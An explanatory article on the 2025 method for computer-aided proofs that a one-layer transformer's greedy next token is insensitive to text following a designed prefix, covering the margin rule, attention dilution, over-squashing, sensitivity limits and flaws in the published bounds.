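# Computer-aided proofs that a trained transformer ignores part of its input

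## What the proof claims, and about which model

A transformer is a neural network that reads a text and scores every possible next piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for building large language models. In principle, any part of the input can affect the scores. But for some trained transformers and some opening texts, a program can prove that the model picks the same next piece no matter what a later stretch of the input contains.

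*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents the first method aimed at computer-aided proofs that a trained transformer ignores part of its input. All three authors worked at the University of Maryland, in its computer science department and a joint centre for quantum information, and Coudron also belonged to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They posted a first version on 9 February 2025 and a revision on 25 May.

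Stambler and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can prove limits on the behaviour of one specific trained transformer. Much of the earlier theory concerned what no transformer of a certain kind can compute, or what happens as the text grows without end. In 2024, for instance, Barbero and colleagues proved that transformers without position information show "over-squashing" in the limit, meaning that the internal representations of different inputs draw arbitrarily close together. Stambler and colleagues point out that this does not directly constrain the model's output. Two internal states can be very close together and still produce different next words. Stambler and colleagues therefore wanted a guarantee about the output itself, for one particular set of weights. The uses they had in mind included safety evaluations and limits on prompting.

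They say that the opening text "overwhelms" the model. In plainer terms, the model is *insensitive* to what comes after that text. The proofs are computer-aided in that people derived the inequalities by hand and a program evaluates them on the model's weights.

### From a text to the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most are fragments of words. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples, and add that common words such as "is" often get their own token. The model in the 2025 paper uses the 30,522-token vocabulary of BERT, an older language model from Google.

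The first step is the *embedding*. A table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model replaces each input token with its row. In the 2025 experiment, each row has 512 numbers. After this step, the model works with lists of numbers, or vectors, one for each position in the text.

*Attention* moves information between positions. An attention head has three learned matrices, which turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To work out the new vector at the last position, the head takes the query there and multiplies it with the key at every position (an inner product, divided by a constant). The result is one *attention score* per position. The softmax function then turns the scores a_1, …, a_n into weights that sum to one:

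weight of position j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_n))

The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first position gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each. A low score makes a weight small but never zero, so a proof of insensitivity cannot rely on part of the input getting zero weight.

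Nothing so far depends on word order, and without information about position a transformer would treat its input as a "bag of words", as Phuong and Hutter note. The 2025 model adds that information through *rotary positional encoding* (RoPE). Before taking the inner product of a query and a key, the head groups the coordinates of each into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a rate that differs from pair to pair. The rotation common to the query and the key cancels in the inner product, so the score depends on the two tokens and the distance between them. The same key can therefore get a high score three positions back and a low one thirty positions back.

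The model applies *layer normalisation* before attention. This subtracts the mean from a set of numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Language models ordinarily normalise each token's vector separately, but the formal definition in the 2025 paper takes the mean and variance of each of the 512 coordinates over all positions in the text. Changing one token late in the text therefore changes the means and variances, and with them the normalised vector of every other token, including those in the opening. The later text can affect the output through both attention and normalisation, so a proof has to bound both effects.

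The *feed-forward part* processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a learned offset, replaces every negative number with zero (the ReLU function) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the 2025 model, attention and the feed-forward part run in parallel on the same normalised vectors, and the layer adds their results to those vectors.

Last comes *unembedding*. One more matrix turns the vector at the final position into 30,522 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the *output logits*. With x for the normalised embeddings, the whole model fits on one line:

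output logits = Unembed(Attention(x) + FeedForward(x) + x), read off at the last position

The 2025 paper assumes *greedy choice*, where the model outputs the token with the highest output logit. Its guarantee therefore does not cover a chatbot that uses a second softmax to turn the logits into probabilities and then samples its words at random.

The design follows GPT-NeoX, an open-source language model, but has one layer where GPT-NeoX has many. Stambler and colleagues list two other differences: attention and the feed-forward part share one normalisation, and there is no attention mask. A mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, as left-to-right text generation requires. Its absence does limited harm here, because the last position in a one-layer model attends to the whole text with or without a mask. The column-wise normalisation is another difference, which the paper does not list,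 and it matters more for extending the proof to an ordinary model.

### One token for every continuation

The input consists of a *prefix* s of n_fix fixed tokens, then a *continuation* t of n_free tokens that may vary, then a fixed *query token* q, which is a question mark in the 2025 experiment. Stambler and colleagues fix q because the final token strongly affects the output logits. The model computes the next token at q's position, all the attention scores that affect the output come from q's query, and q's own vector is added directly to the final sum.

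Write F(s + t + q) for the token that the model picks by greedy choice. The model is insensitive, for this prefix and this query token, if there is one token k such that

F(s + t + q) = k for every allowed continuation t.

The claim is hard to prove because it covers every possible continuation. With BERT's vocabulary, ten free positions allow 30,522¹⁰ continuations, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴. Trying them all at a billion model runs a second would take about 2 × 10²⁸ years.

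Random testing cannot prove the claim. A tester who draws a billion continuations and never sees the next token change can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three continuations in a billion change it. There could still be 2 × 10³⁶ exceptions. Tests on natural text are weaker still, because exceptions need not look like anything a person would write. A directed search is better at finding exceptions than random draws, and a single exception refutes the claim, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

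There is also good reason to expect, by default, that some inputs will change a model's output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) borrows from control theory the idea of a reachable set, which here means all the outputs someone can get from a language model by choosing part of its input. The experiments took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and looked for short prompts that would make a model produce a given next token. With ten prompt tokens or fewer, the token that came next in the article was reachable more than 97 per cent of the time. Some of the tokens the model had rated least likely were also reachable. An insensitive model is one whose reachable set contains only one token. Such a model can exist despite these results, because its free tokens are accompanied by a prefix that someone has chosen, but the results do suggest that insensitivity requires some deliberate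 setup.

Insensitivity covers much larger changes to the input than ordinary robustness does, because all n_free tokens may change at once, each into anything in the vocabulary. A robustness proof for an image classifier covers all pictures whose pixels differ from a given picture by at most some small amount. For text, the usual counterpart is a change to one word or a few. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) defines sensitivity in this local way, as the effect on the final representation of changing a single token before the last one. Its argument uses the fact that, in a masked transformer with bounded attention scores, each weight at position j is at most a constant divided by j, so one token counts for less as the text grows. This fact is much less useful for proving insensitivity, because the small effects of many changed tokens can add up to a large one.

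The two properties also differ in whether they are desirable. Robustness makes a classifier more useful, but it is a defect if a model's answer provably doesn't depend on which ten-token question it is given.

### Three choices that fix the claim

"The model ignores what follows" can mean several things, some far stronger than others.

Proofs can differ in which continuations they allow. The strong version allows any tokens. A weaker version allows only rearrangements of one known string, which together form a *reordering class*. Stambler and colleagues motivate the weaker version with two code snippets that differ only in whether the line "a = 1" comes before or after "b = a + 1". A model that cannot distinguish the two orders cannot detect that one of the programs uses a variable before defining it.

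Reordering also makes the proof easier. The mean and variance over all positions stay the same when tokens trade places, so reordering can't affect the output through normalisation. In the one-layer model, only the rotary encoding can still make the output depend on the order. The published experiment tested only reordering classes.

A claim that covers only reorderings of the same tokens is much weaker than one about arbitrary tokens. For ten distinct tokens, the weaker claim can be checked without a proof by running a small model on all 3,628,800 orderings. For 25 distinct tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings, so a proof is the only way. The claim about arbitrary tokens implies the weaker claim for every collection of tokens of the same length. Establishing the stronger claim from the weaker one would take a proof for each of the roughly 2 × 10³⁸ collections of ten tokens, and then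 a check that all of them give the same next token.

The 2025 definition requires "the output of the model" to stay the same, and in the theorem this means the greedily chosen token. A stronger requirement, that the whole probability distribution over next tokens stay the same, would be almost impossible to meet. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in masked language models built from smooth functions, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same state. The theorem in that paper does not cover the 2025 model, which has no mask and uses ReLU, which is not smooth. But the softmax argument above suggests a similar conclusion,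 because every position gets some weight, so changing a token will nearly always shift the sum a little.

Different final vectors can give the same token the highest output logit. The unembedding matrix divides the space of these vectors into regions, one for each token that can come out highest. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows these regions in a flat slice through the space for Qwen-2, a language model with half a billion parameters. The vector after "The quick brown fox" lies in the region of "jumps", the vector after "https://" in that of "www", and the vector after "In a distant future" in that of the comma. Insensitivity means that the final vectors for all 7 × 10⁴⁴ continuations lie in one region, though the vectors themselves may differ.

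A claim about the whole generated text is stronger than a claim about the next token. As Meyer and colleagues observe, the regions in which the next n tokens are the same become exponentially smaller as n grows, so it becomes harder to fit every continuation into one of them. A proof can still proceed step by step. Once the first generated token is known to be k for every continuation, k is added to the end of the fixed part of the input, and a second proof can try to establish the next token. The generated text is proved to be the same for every continuation until a step fails. It may well stay the same after that, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Stambler and colleagues ran this kind of check over several generated tokens.

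The 2025 paper's definition of an overwhelmed model requires slightly more than its theorem proves about length. Under the definition, the output must be the same for every continuation of *at most* n_free tokens. The theorem and the algorithm assume a fixed total length of n_fix + n_free + 1 tokens, counting the query token, so they cover only continuations of exactly n_free tokens.

A proof for one length does not carry over to shorter ones, because each token takes a share of the attention, changes the means and variances, and pushes the query token a step further from the prefix, which changes the rotary scores. Proving the property as defined requires running the algorithm once for each length from 1 to n_free, running the model once on the empty continuation, and checking that the same token wins every time. Suppose the proofs succeed at every length, but the winner is "the" for continuations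 of up to nine tokens and "a" for those of ten. The model then ignores the content of the continuation but still responds to its length, so it does not meet the definition. Checking that the winners match takes almost no extra compute, because each run already evaluates the model on one example, which shows which token wins.

### The margin rule

For the remaining step, Stambler and colleagues use two numbers to turn a statement about 7 × 10⁴⁴ continuations into something a program can check.

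The first is the *worst-case deviation*, W, which is the most that any output logit can differ between two allowed continuations. There are too many continuations to measure W directly, but a program can compute an upper bound on it by working through the layer one component at a time, and any upper bound can be used in place of W.

The second number is the *margin*, the highest output logit minus a competitor's. The most important competitor is the runner-up, and Stambler and colleagues call the margin over it the "peak-to-peak difference". Computing it takes one run of the model on any allowed continuation.

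The rule says that if the margin over the runner-up exceeds 2W for some allowed continuation, the model is insensitive. The proof is short. Let z_i(t) be the output logit of token i when the continuation is t. Take the continuation t₀ on which the program measured the margin, and let k be the winner there. By assumption, z_k(t₀) − z_j(t₀) > 2W for every other token j. Now let t be any other allowed continuation. No output logit differs by more than W between t₀ and t, so

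z_k(t) ≥ z_k(t₀) − W and z_j(t) ≤ z_j(t₀) + W.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

z_k(t) − z_j(t) ≥ z_k(t₀) − z_j(t₀) − 2W > 0.

Token k therefore still beats token j. This holds for every j and every t, so k wins on every allowed continuation.

The rule uses a factor of two because the winner's logit may fall while the runner-up's rises. Suppose the winner has an output logit of 9.0 and the runner-up 6.0, a margin of 3.0. If W is 1.4, the winner can drop to 7.6 and the runner-up can rise to 7.4, so the winner stays ahead. If W is 1.6, the winner can drop to 7.4 and the runner-up can rise to 7.6, so the rule doesn't establish which stays ahead. The margin must be strictly greater than 2W because a margin of exactly 2W would allow a tie.

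The rule is cautious, sometimes very cautious. If a continuation raises every output logit by 5, the winner stays the same, but W is at least 5, so the rule requires a margin above 10. The margin must also be large enough to cover the winner's largest fall and the runner-up's largest rise happening on the same continuation, which may be impossible. Finally, the program uses an upper bound on W, so any slack in that bound adds twice as much to the required margin.

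For this reason the algorithm can return "insensitive" (in the paper's wording, "Overwhelmed") or "inconclusive", but never "sensitive". It returns "insensitive" if the margin exceeds twice the bound, in which case the inequalities above are the proof. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". The method is *sound*, which means that it never returns "insensitive" for a model that is sensitive. It is not *exact*, because it can return "inconclusive" for a model that is insensitive.

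A user who gets "inconclusive" has learned little about the model. The next token may depend on the continuation, or it may not and the bound on W was too loose to prove it. Because the rule needs only one continuation with a large enough margin, the user can validly try a few more and keep the largest margin found. These runs may also turn up two continuations with different next tokens, which proves without any bounds that the next token depends on the continuation.

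## Choosing a prefix: why long prefixes drown out what follows

The margin rule succeeds when the continuation can move the output logits only a little. Choosing a long prefix is a simple way to arrange this. Attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the prefix reduces what is left for the continuation.

### How long is long enough

The quantity to control is the *free mass*, the share of the query token's attention that falls on the continuation. Write A for the sum of exp(score) over the free positions and B for the same sum over the prefix. Then

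free mass ≤ A / (A + B).

The two sides would be equal if the query token did not attend to itself, and attending to itself only lowers the free mass.

Let m be the lowest attention score that any prefix token can get, and suppose that no free token, in any allowed continuation, scores above m + D. Each prefix position then adds at least e^m to B, and each free position adds at most e^(m+D) to A. The fraction rises with A and falls with B, so it is largest at those two extremes. The factor e^m cancels, which leaves the *dilution bound*:

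free mass ≤ n_free e^D / (n_fix + n_free e^D).

A prefix of n_free e^D (1 − p)/p tokens is enough to keep the free mass to at most p. With 30 free tokens and a ceiling of 5 per cent, (1 − p)/p is 19. If D is 0, meaning that no free token scores higher than the lowest-scoring prefix token, the prefix needs 570 tokens. It needs about 4,200 at D = 2 and about 84,600 at D = 5. The required length grows in proportion to the number of free tokens, but is multiplied by about 2.7 for each unit added to D.

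So it helps to choose prefix tokens that get high scores from the query token, as well as to add more of them. If every prefix token outscores every possible free token by at least 2, then D is −2 and about 77 tokens are enough. In a layer with several attention heads, the prefix has to outweigh the free tokens in every head, since each has its own scores and D.

The bound is loose when the prefix tokens' scores vary widely, because D depends on the lowest-scoring prefix token. Suppose 569 prefix tokens and all 30 free tokens score 0, and one more prefix token scores −5. The free mass is still about 5 per cent, but D is now 5 and the bound rises to 89 per cent. A program avoids this by adding up the exponentials of the prefix's actual scores.

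Stambler and colleagues give a version of the bound in an appendix. Their printed upper bound on the free mass is missing the factor e^D in the numerator, so it falls as D rises, when it should rise. Their bound on the prefix's share is correct, and their limit theorem, described below, uses that bound.

### Over-squashing

The idea that a network can lose part of its input by compressing too much information into one vector comes from graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a graph. In each round, a node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. The number of nodes that feed into one vector can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, while the vector stays the same size. In a tree where every node has two children, for example, ten rounds bring information from 1,024 leaves into the root's vector. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language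 Modeling* (2026) defines over-squashing as the resulting over-compression. Alon and Yahav described this bottleneck in 2021.

A transformer is a network of the same sort, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edge strengths. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues compared a long text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the text grows, which they call "representational collapse".

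The proof goes layer by layer. One extra token receives a vanishing share of the attention in a long text, so the two weighted sums converge. The layer also adds the last token's own vector, which is the same in both texts because that token is a repeat. The layer's outputs for the two texts are therefore close, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

The theorem assumes that all the token vectors are bounded and that positional information fades to zero with distance. The second assumption is restrictive, and Barbero and colleagues show what can happen without it. When the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, the total difference between the two sets of weights tends to 0.92, out of a maximum of 2, as the texts grow longer. Rotary encoding does not strictly meet the assumption either, because for a fixed query and key, the rotations make the score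 oscillate with distance, and it need not settle.

They found collapse at quite short lengths. When they asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Getting the first digit of a string that started with a zero, followed by ones, was considerably easier. In Gemma 7B, a smaller model whose internal states they could inspect, adding another 1 to a string of about 50 ones changed the final vector by little more than rounding error. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Repetition seems to matter as much as length, so a repeated token is a natural candidate for a prefix.

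Barbero and colleagues also bound how strongly the final vector responds to a small change in one input vector. The bound adds up every route information can take from that position to the last one, weighting each route by the attention along it. In a masked model with two layers and five tokens, the first token has five routes to the final position and the last token has one. This gives early text, including a prefix, an advantage. But the derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input, and swapping one token for another can change them a great deal. The bound is also only an upper limit on the response, and trained models often learn to favour recent tokens, which works against the prefix.

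The collapse theorem compares only pairs of nearly identical texts, so it does not prove insensitivity.

### Functions that flip with a single bit

Theorists have separately studied which functions a transformer can compute when its answer must depend on small details. The standard example is *parity*, whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, no matter how long the string is.

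Hahn proved in 2020 that under two formal models of attention, no transformer computes parity at every length. Hahn and Rofin (2024) restate the reason as a bound in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* In a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the length n. This is the dilution bound with one free token. A transformer that computes parity must change its output by a fixed amount whenever a bit flips, but in a long enough string no single bit can change it that much.

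Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides by a standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Chiang and Cholak used it in 2022 to build a transformer that computes parity, but they could not get a transformer to learn parity through training. Hahn and Rofin explain this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns through *average sensitivity*, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that reports the first bit.

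A transformer with high average sensitivity is provably brittle, if its width exceeds twelve times its number of layers and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose such a model computes parity with outputs of exactly −1 and 1, and all its weights are then changed by a tiny random amount. On long inputs, the average squared change in the output is almost 1 or more, which is as bad as replacing every answer with 0. Training is unlikely to find or keep such brittle weights. Trained transformers therefore tend towards functions that ignore most changes to a single input symbol, which is encouraging for anyone looking for insensitivity.

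*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of layer normalisation precise. Implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The paper studies unmasked transformers with fixed position encodings and bounded weights, which read a string of bits followed by an end symbol. The model must answer yes with a score of at least ξ or no with a score of at most −ξ, where ξ is a fixed margin.

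If ε is positive, no such model can compute a non-constant function on long enough strings. For a non-constant function, flipping some bit must change the score by 2ξ, but flipping a bit changes it by at most C/n, so the model fails once n exceeds C/(2ξ). This applies even to the function that returns the first bit.

The constant C can be very large because each layer can contribute a factor of up to 1 + 1/√ε, which is 317 for the common choice of ε = 0.00001. Over twelve layers, these factors multiply to about 10³⁰. The bound includes this product twice, once for each of the two strings, so the length at which failure is certain could have sixty digits. In the same paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths.

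If ε is exactly zero, there is no such ceiling, and the result holds for almost all settings of the weights, meaning all but a set of zero volume. Training could in principle end up inside that set. For a model with L layers of width d, almost every setting gives at least n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5) strings, for all large enough n, on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity and the first-bit function have no such strings, so almost every setting fails on both. The theorem does not rule out majority, which has exponentially many.

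Many small effects can still add up, but a long fixed prefix limits their number. If only n_free tokens can vary, replacing them all one at a time produces a total change of at most n_free C/n. For fixed n_free, this bound goes to zero as the prefix grows.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* carries out this step for deep masked models with rotary encoding, an unchanged last token and, as the model is written, no layer normalisation. Changing K earlier tokens moves the output by at most K C (ln n)^(L−1)/n, and the paper proves that the logarithms cannot be removed in general. So no fixed model can compute, with a fixed margin, a task where changing at most a constant times n^α tokens, for some α below 1, changes the answer on infinitely many inputs. Arithmetic is one such task because changing one digit can change the result.

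This means that a long enough prefix makes a model of any depth insensitive to what follows, provided the margin does not shrink as the prefix grows. But for twelve layers, (ln n)¹¹/n rises until n is about 60,000 and falls below 1 only when n passes 5 × 10¹⁷.

### The limit theorem for a repeated token

Stambler and colleagues prove their own limit theorem for the one-layer model without positional encoding. The prefix is one token r repeated n_fix times, and the query token is also r. The total length n_ctx grows while n_free/n_ctx tends to zero, so the continuation can grow too, but more slowly, for example from 100 free tokens in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. Under these conditions, the worst-case deviation W tends to zero. So if the margin is positive when the whole input consists of copies of r, the model is insensitive at every sufficiently large length.

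As the prefix grows, the free tokens become too few to affect the means and variances that the model uses for normalisation. D stays bounded, so the free mass tends to zero by the dilution bound. The margin does not shrink, because when every token is r, all the value vectors are identical and their weighted average is that same vector at any length. One small calculation therefore gives the margin for all lengths.

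The model normalises across positions, which is unusual, so in a constant sequence it subtracts r's embedding from itself and leaves only the learned offset. The limiting output depends on that offset and the later weights, but not on r. For example, a long enough run of "cat" leads to the same next token as a long enough run of "tax". The margin condition therefore holds for every repeated token or for none. With ordinary normalisation, the limit would in general depend on the token.

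The same normalisation can make the required length very large. As the sequence becomes nearly constant, its variance approaches zero and the model divides by about √ε. With ε = 0.00001 and a learned scale of 1, a free token whose embedding differs from r's by 0.1 in some coordinate differs by about 32 after normalisation, which can produce large attention scores. The limit requires only that the gap in scores be bounded. The theorem does not guarantee that the bound is small, although Stambler and colleagues call it "a small constant". If D were 20, the dilution bound would require about 280 billion prefix tokens to keep 30 free tokens to 5 per cent of the attention.

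Leaving out positional encoding is probably the least serious of the simplifications. Stambler and colleagues justify it by saying that rotary encodings carry no information in the limit. As noted above, that is doubtful, but the dilution argument does not depend on that claim. Rotation never changes a vector's length, so the scores stay bounded at every distance, and rotary encoding does not change the value vectors. The restrictions to one layer and to a single repeated token matter much more. The theorem does not cover a prefix of ordinary prose or any prompt whose final token differs from the repeated one, such as a prompt ending in the question mark used in the 2025 experiment.

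### Finding one fact in a long text

Current language models can often answer a question about a single sentence in a hundred thousand tokens of other material. Their output must then depend on a tiny fraction of the input, so long texts don't drown out everything in them.

An attention head can pick out one token from a very long text if that token's score is far enough above the others. If one token scores g higher than each of n others, its weight is e^g/(e^g + n), which is one half when g equals ln n. To hold half the attention, the token needs a lead of 6.9 against a thousand others, 11.5 against a hundred thousand, and 13.8 against a million. Because the required lead grows only logarithmically, a moderately wide range of scores is enough. Hahn and Rofin make the same point about the first-bit function, which transformers can represent well if their scores grow with the logarithm of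 the input length.

A head like this can require an impractically long prefix. If the free tokens can all get attention scores 11.5 higher than the prefix tokens, limiting 30 of them to a combined 5 per cent of the head's attention takes about 57 million prefix tokens.

This evidence is consistent with the limit theorems. A model with fixed weights has a maximum attention score, and past a length exponential in that maximum, even the sharpest head can no longer concentrate on its target. Successful retrieval also does not rule out a short prefix that drowns out what follows. In the usual retrieval test, the surrounding text is ordinary and the question asks for the hidden fact, so the query token tends to score that fact highly. With a designed prefix, the query token need not score anything in the continuation highly. Retrieval can fail even when the question asks for the exact token, as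 with Gemini 1.5 and the final zero, though a hint to check carefully helped significantly in that case.

### From a limit to one model at one length

A limit theorem guarantees that each model meeting its conditions becomes insensitive beyond some length, but it does not give that length. Two models with the same architecture can both satisfy the theorem, yet one becomes insensitive at 500 tokens and the other only at 10¹⁷, because the constants depend on the trained weights. A context window of a million tokens is too short to reach the second threshold.

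Finite tests cannot settle the matter, because the theorem is consistent with a model that still responds to the continuation after 100,000 prefix tokens and with one that stops responding after 200. The theorem also allows a longer finite prefix to do worse than a shorter one if the added tokens attract little attention or reduce the margin.

The limit still gives a reason to try long, repetitive prefixes, and it shows that D and the margin determine whether they will work. Proving the claim for one trained model at one length requires replacing every "bounded" in the argument with a number computed from the weights. The dilution bound already holds at any length, so the remaining task is to find how high a free token can score, how low a prefix token can score, and how far the attention left on free tokens can push the output logits.

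## Bounding a one-layer model step by step

Stambler and colleagues call their procedure for arbitrary continuations Algorithm 1. Given the model's weights, a prefix, a query token and a total length, it computes an upper bound on the worst-case deviation W, then applies the margin rule by comparing this bound with half the margin.

The bound follows the structure of the model, which adds up the attention output, the feed-forward output and the query token's own normalised vector (the identity part) before unembedding. This gives

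W ≤ U × (W_att + M × W_norm + W_norm).

W_norm is the largest possible difference in any coordinate of the query token's normalised vector between two allowed continuations, and W_att is the same quantity for the attention output. M and U are the *Lipschitz constants* of the feed-forward part and the unembedding. A function with Lipschitz constant 3 turns a difference of 1 between two inputs into a difference of at most 3 between the outputs. The size of a difference is the largest change in any one coordinate.

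Each free token affects many quantities at once. The algorithm lets these linked quantities vary independently, which Stambler and colleagues call "lifting". This enlarges the set of possibilities, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so the bound stays valid. But the larger set includes combinations that no continuation can produce, which makes the bound loose.

### How far the normalisation can move

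If a coordinate has mean μ and variance v over all positions in the text, the 2025 model replaces an embedding entry e with

γ (e − μ) / √(v + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant. This is the same as scale × e + shift, with

scale = γ / √(v + ε) and shift = β − scale × μ.

In each coordinate, all the tokens in the text share the same scale and shift. The continuation affects the scale and shift only through μ and v, so the algorithm first finds how much μ and v can vary.

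The entries for the prefix and the query token are known. A free token's entry lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the vocabulary. The mean is lowest when every free entry takes the smallest value and highest when every free entry takes the largest. To bound the variance, the algorithm bounds each entry's squared distance from the mean, letting the mean take any value in its range.

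Suppose a text has 100 positions, 10 of them free. In one coordinate, half of the 90 fixed entries are 0.5 and half are −0.5, and the vocabulary's entries range from −1 to 1. The mean can then range from −0.1 to 0.1, and the variance bounds are 0.225 and 0.445. With γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, the scale is between 1.50 and 2.11 and the shift is between −0.21 and 0.21.

To bound the change in a token's normalised entry, the algorithm multiplies the size of its embedding entry by the width of the scale's range, then adds the width of the shift's range. For a query token with an embedding entry of 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.42, or about 0.73. The normalised entry can only vary between 0.71 and 1.11, a range of 0.39. The bound is nearly twice as large because it combines the largest scale with a shift that cannot occur with it.

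W_norm is the largest such bound over all coordinates. Stambler and colleagues also take the maximum over every token in the vocabulary, which is unnecessary because the query token is fixed. A program can use only the query token's entries and get a smaller bound without extra computation.

The printed range for the shift also needs correcting, because it covers scale × μ and the shift is β − scale × μ. Both ranges have the same width, so W_norm is unaffected. But the attention scores depend on the shift itself, so a program has to use the range of β − scale × μ to compute them.

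### Attention scores and the free mass

Queries and keys are linear functions of normalised vectors, so an attention score expands into a sum of 512 × 512 = 262,144 products. Each product contains one coordinate of the query token's normalised vector, one coordinate of the key token's, and a coefficient that depends on the learned matrices and the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

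To find the lowest and highest possible score for each position, the algorithm finds the range of each product separately and adds up the ranges. For a prefix position, only the scale and shift can vary. For a free position, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the lowest and highest results.

This step can lose a lot of precision, because each coordinate appears in many products and the algorithm can give it a different value in each. Suppose the score is xy − xz, where y and z are both 1 and x is between −1 and 1. The score is always zero, but the bounds on the separate products allow anything from −2 to 2.

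The published pseudocode has two inconsistencies that matter to anyone implementing it. Its caption describes a lower bound, but the code computes an upper bound. Someone who follows the caption would swap the upper and lower bounds and underestimate the free tokens' scores, and the program could then return "insensitive" for a sensitive model. The pseudocode also divides scores by √512, while the model's definition divides by √(512/H), where H is the number of attention heads. The two agree for one head, but with eight heads the true scores are 2.8 times as large as those the pseudocode computes.

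From the score ranges, the algorithm gets a range for the free mass. Call the rest of the attention, which falls on the prefix and the query token, the *fixed mass*. The upper end of the range is the dilution bound again, with each position's own score in place of one worst-case gap D for the whole text:

highest free mass = (sum of exp(highest score) over free positions) / (that sum + the sum of exp(lowest score) over fixed positions).

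Swapping highest and lowest gives the lowest free mass. The fixed mass is one minus the free mass, so its range has the same width.

### From the attention head to the output logits

The continuation can change a head's output in several ways. It can take attention away from the fixed tokens, contribute values of its own, and change the fixed tokens' values through the normalisation. In their Lemma 4.12, Stambler and colleagues have a term for each effect, and W_att is at most the sum of

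- a *reweighting term*: 2 × (width of the fixed mass's range) × (largest entry in any fixed token's normalised vector);
- a *free-token term*: 2 × (highest free mass) × (largest entry in any token's value vector);
- a *renormalisation term*: (highest free mass) × (Lipschitz constant of the value matrix) × (largest change in any fixed token's normalised vector).

The free-token term has a factor of two because the free tokens might raise a coordinate as far as possible under one continuation and lower it as far as possible under another. If the layer has several heads, the model concatenates their outputs, so the largest change in any coordinate is the largest change in any head. W_att is therefore the maximum over heads rather than the sum. Many other models multiply the concatenated vector by another matrix that mixes the heads, and a proof for such a model would need to include that matrix.

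The feed-forward part handles each position separately, so its output at the query position changes only if the query token's normalised vector changes. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its two matrices, because replacing negative numbers with zero never increases a difference. A matrix's constant is the largest sum, for any one output, of the absolute values of the entries that feed into it. For example, if an output is 0.5a − 2b + c and each input changes by at most 1, the output changes by at most 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5.

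The unembedding constant U works the same way. Each output logit depends on 512 coordinates, so if the matrix entries have an average size of 0.05, U is about 25.6. A change of 0.1 in every coordinate could then change an output logit by 2.56, but only if every change had the same sign as its matrix entry. If the signs were random, the typical change would be about 0.11.

These factors multiply, so the bound can become very large. If the feed-forward part has 2,048 hidden units and its matrix entries also have an average size of 0.05, M is about 2,600. Suppose the earlier example had 10,000 positions, still with only 10 free tokens and the same mix of fixed entries, which reduces W_norm to 0.008. The feed-forward and identity parts would still contribute 25.6 × 2,600 × 0.008, or over 500, to the bound on W, so the margin would have to exceed 1,000. These numbers are illustrative and do not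 come from the trained model, but the example shows that a small uncertainty in the normalisation can make the bound useless even when the free tokens get almost no attention.

### Normalising each token separately

Ordinary layer normalisation avoids this problem. It takes the mean and variance over the coordinates of one token's vector, so no other token affects the result.

In a text of two tokens with embeddings (1, 3) and (5, 3), ordinary normalisation with γ = 1 and β = 0 turns the first token into (−1, 1), because its coordinates have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The definition in the 2025 paper instead normalises each coordinate across the positions. The first coordinate has the values 1 and 5, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so the first token's entry becomes −1. The second coordinate is 3 in both positions, so its entry becomes 0, and the first token's normalised vector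 is (−1, 0).

If we replace the second token with one whose embedding is (−3, 3), ordinary normalisation still gives (−1, 1) for the first token. Under the paper's definition, the first coordinate now has the values 1 and −3, and the first token becomes (1, 0). Its first entry has changed sign, although the token is the same.

In a one-layer model with ordinary normalisation, the normalised vectors, keys and values of the prefix and the query token are therefore constants. The total length is also fixed, so each prefix position has a fixed distance from the query token and a fixed attention score. The feed-forward and identity parts read only the query token's vector, so their outputs are constant too.

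W_norm is then zero, and the bound shrinks to

W ≤ U × W_att.

The program can compute each prefix score exactly and doesn't need ranges for the scale and shift. Only the free tokens' scores are uncertain, and each depends on a known table of tokens and positions. The renormalisation term vanishes because the fixed tokens' values are constant.

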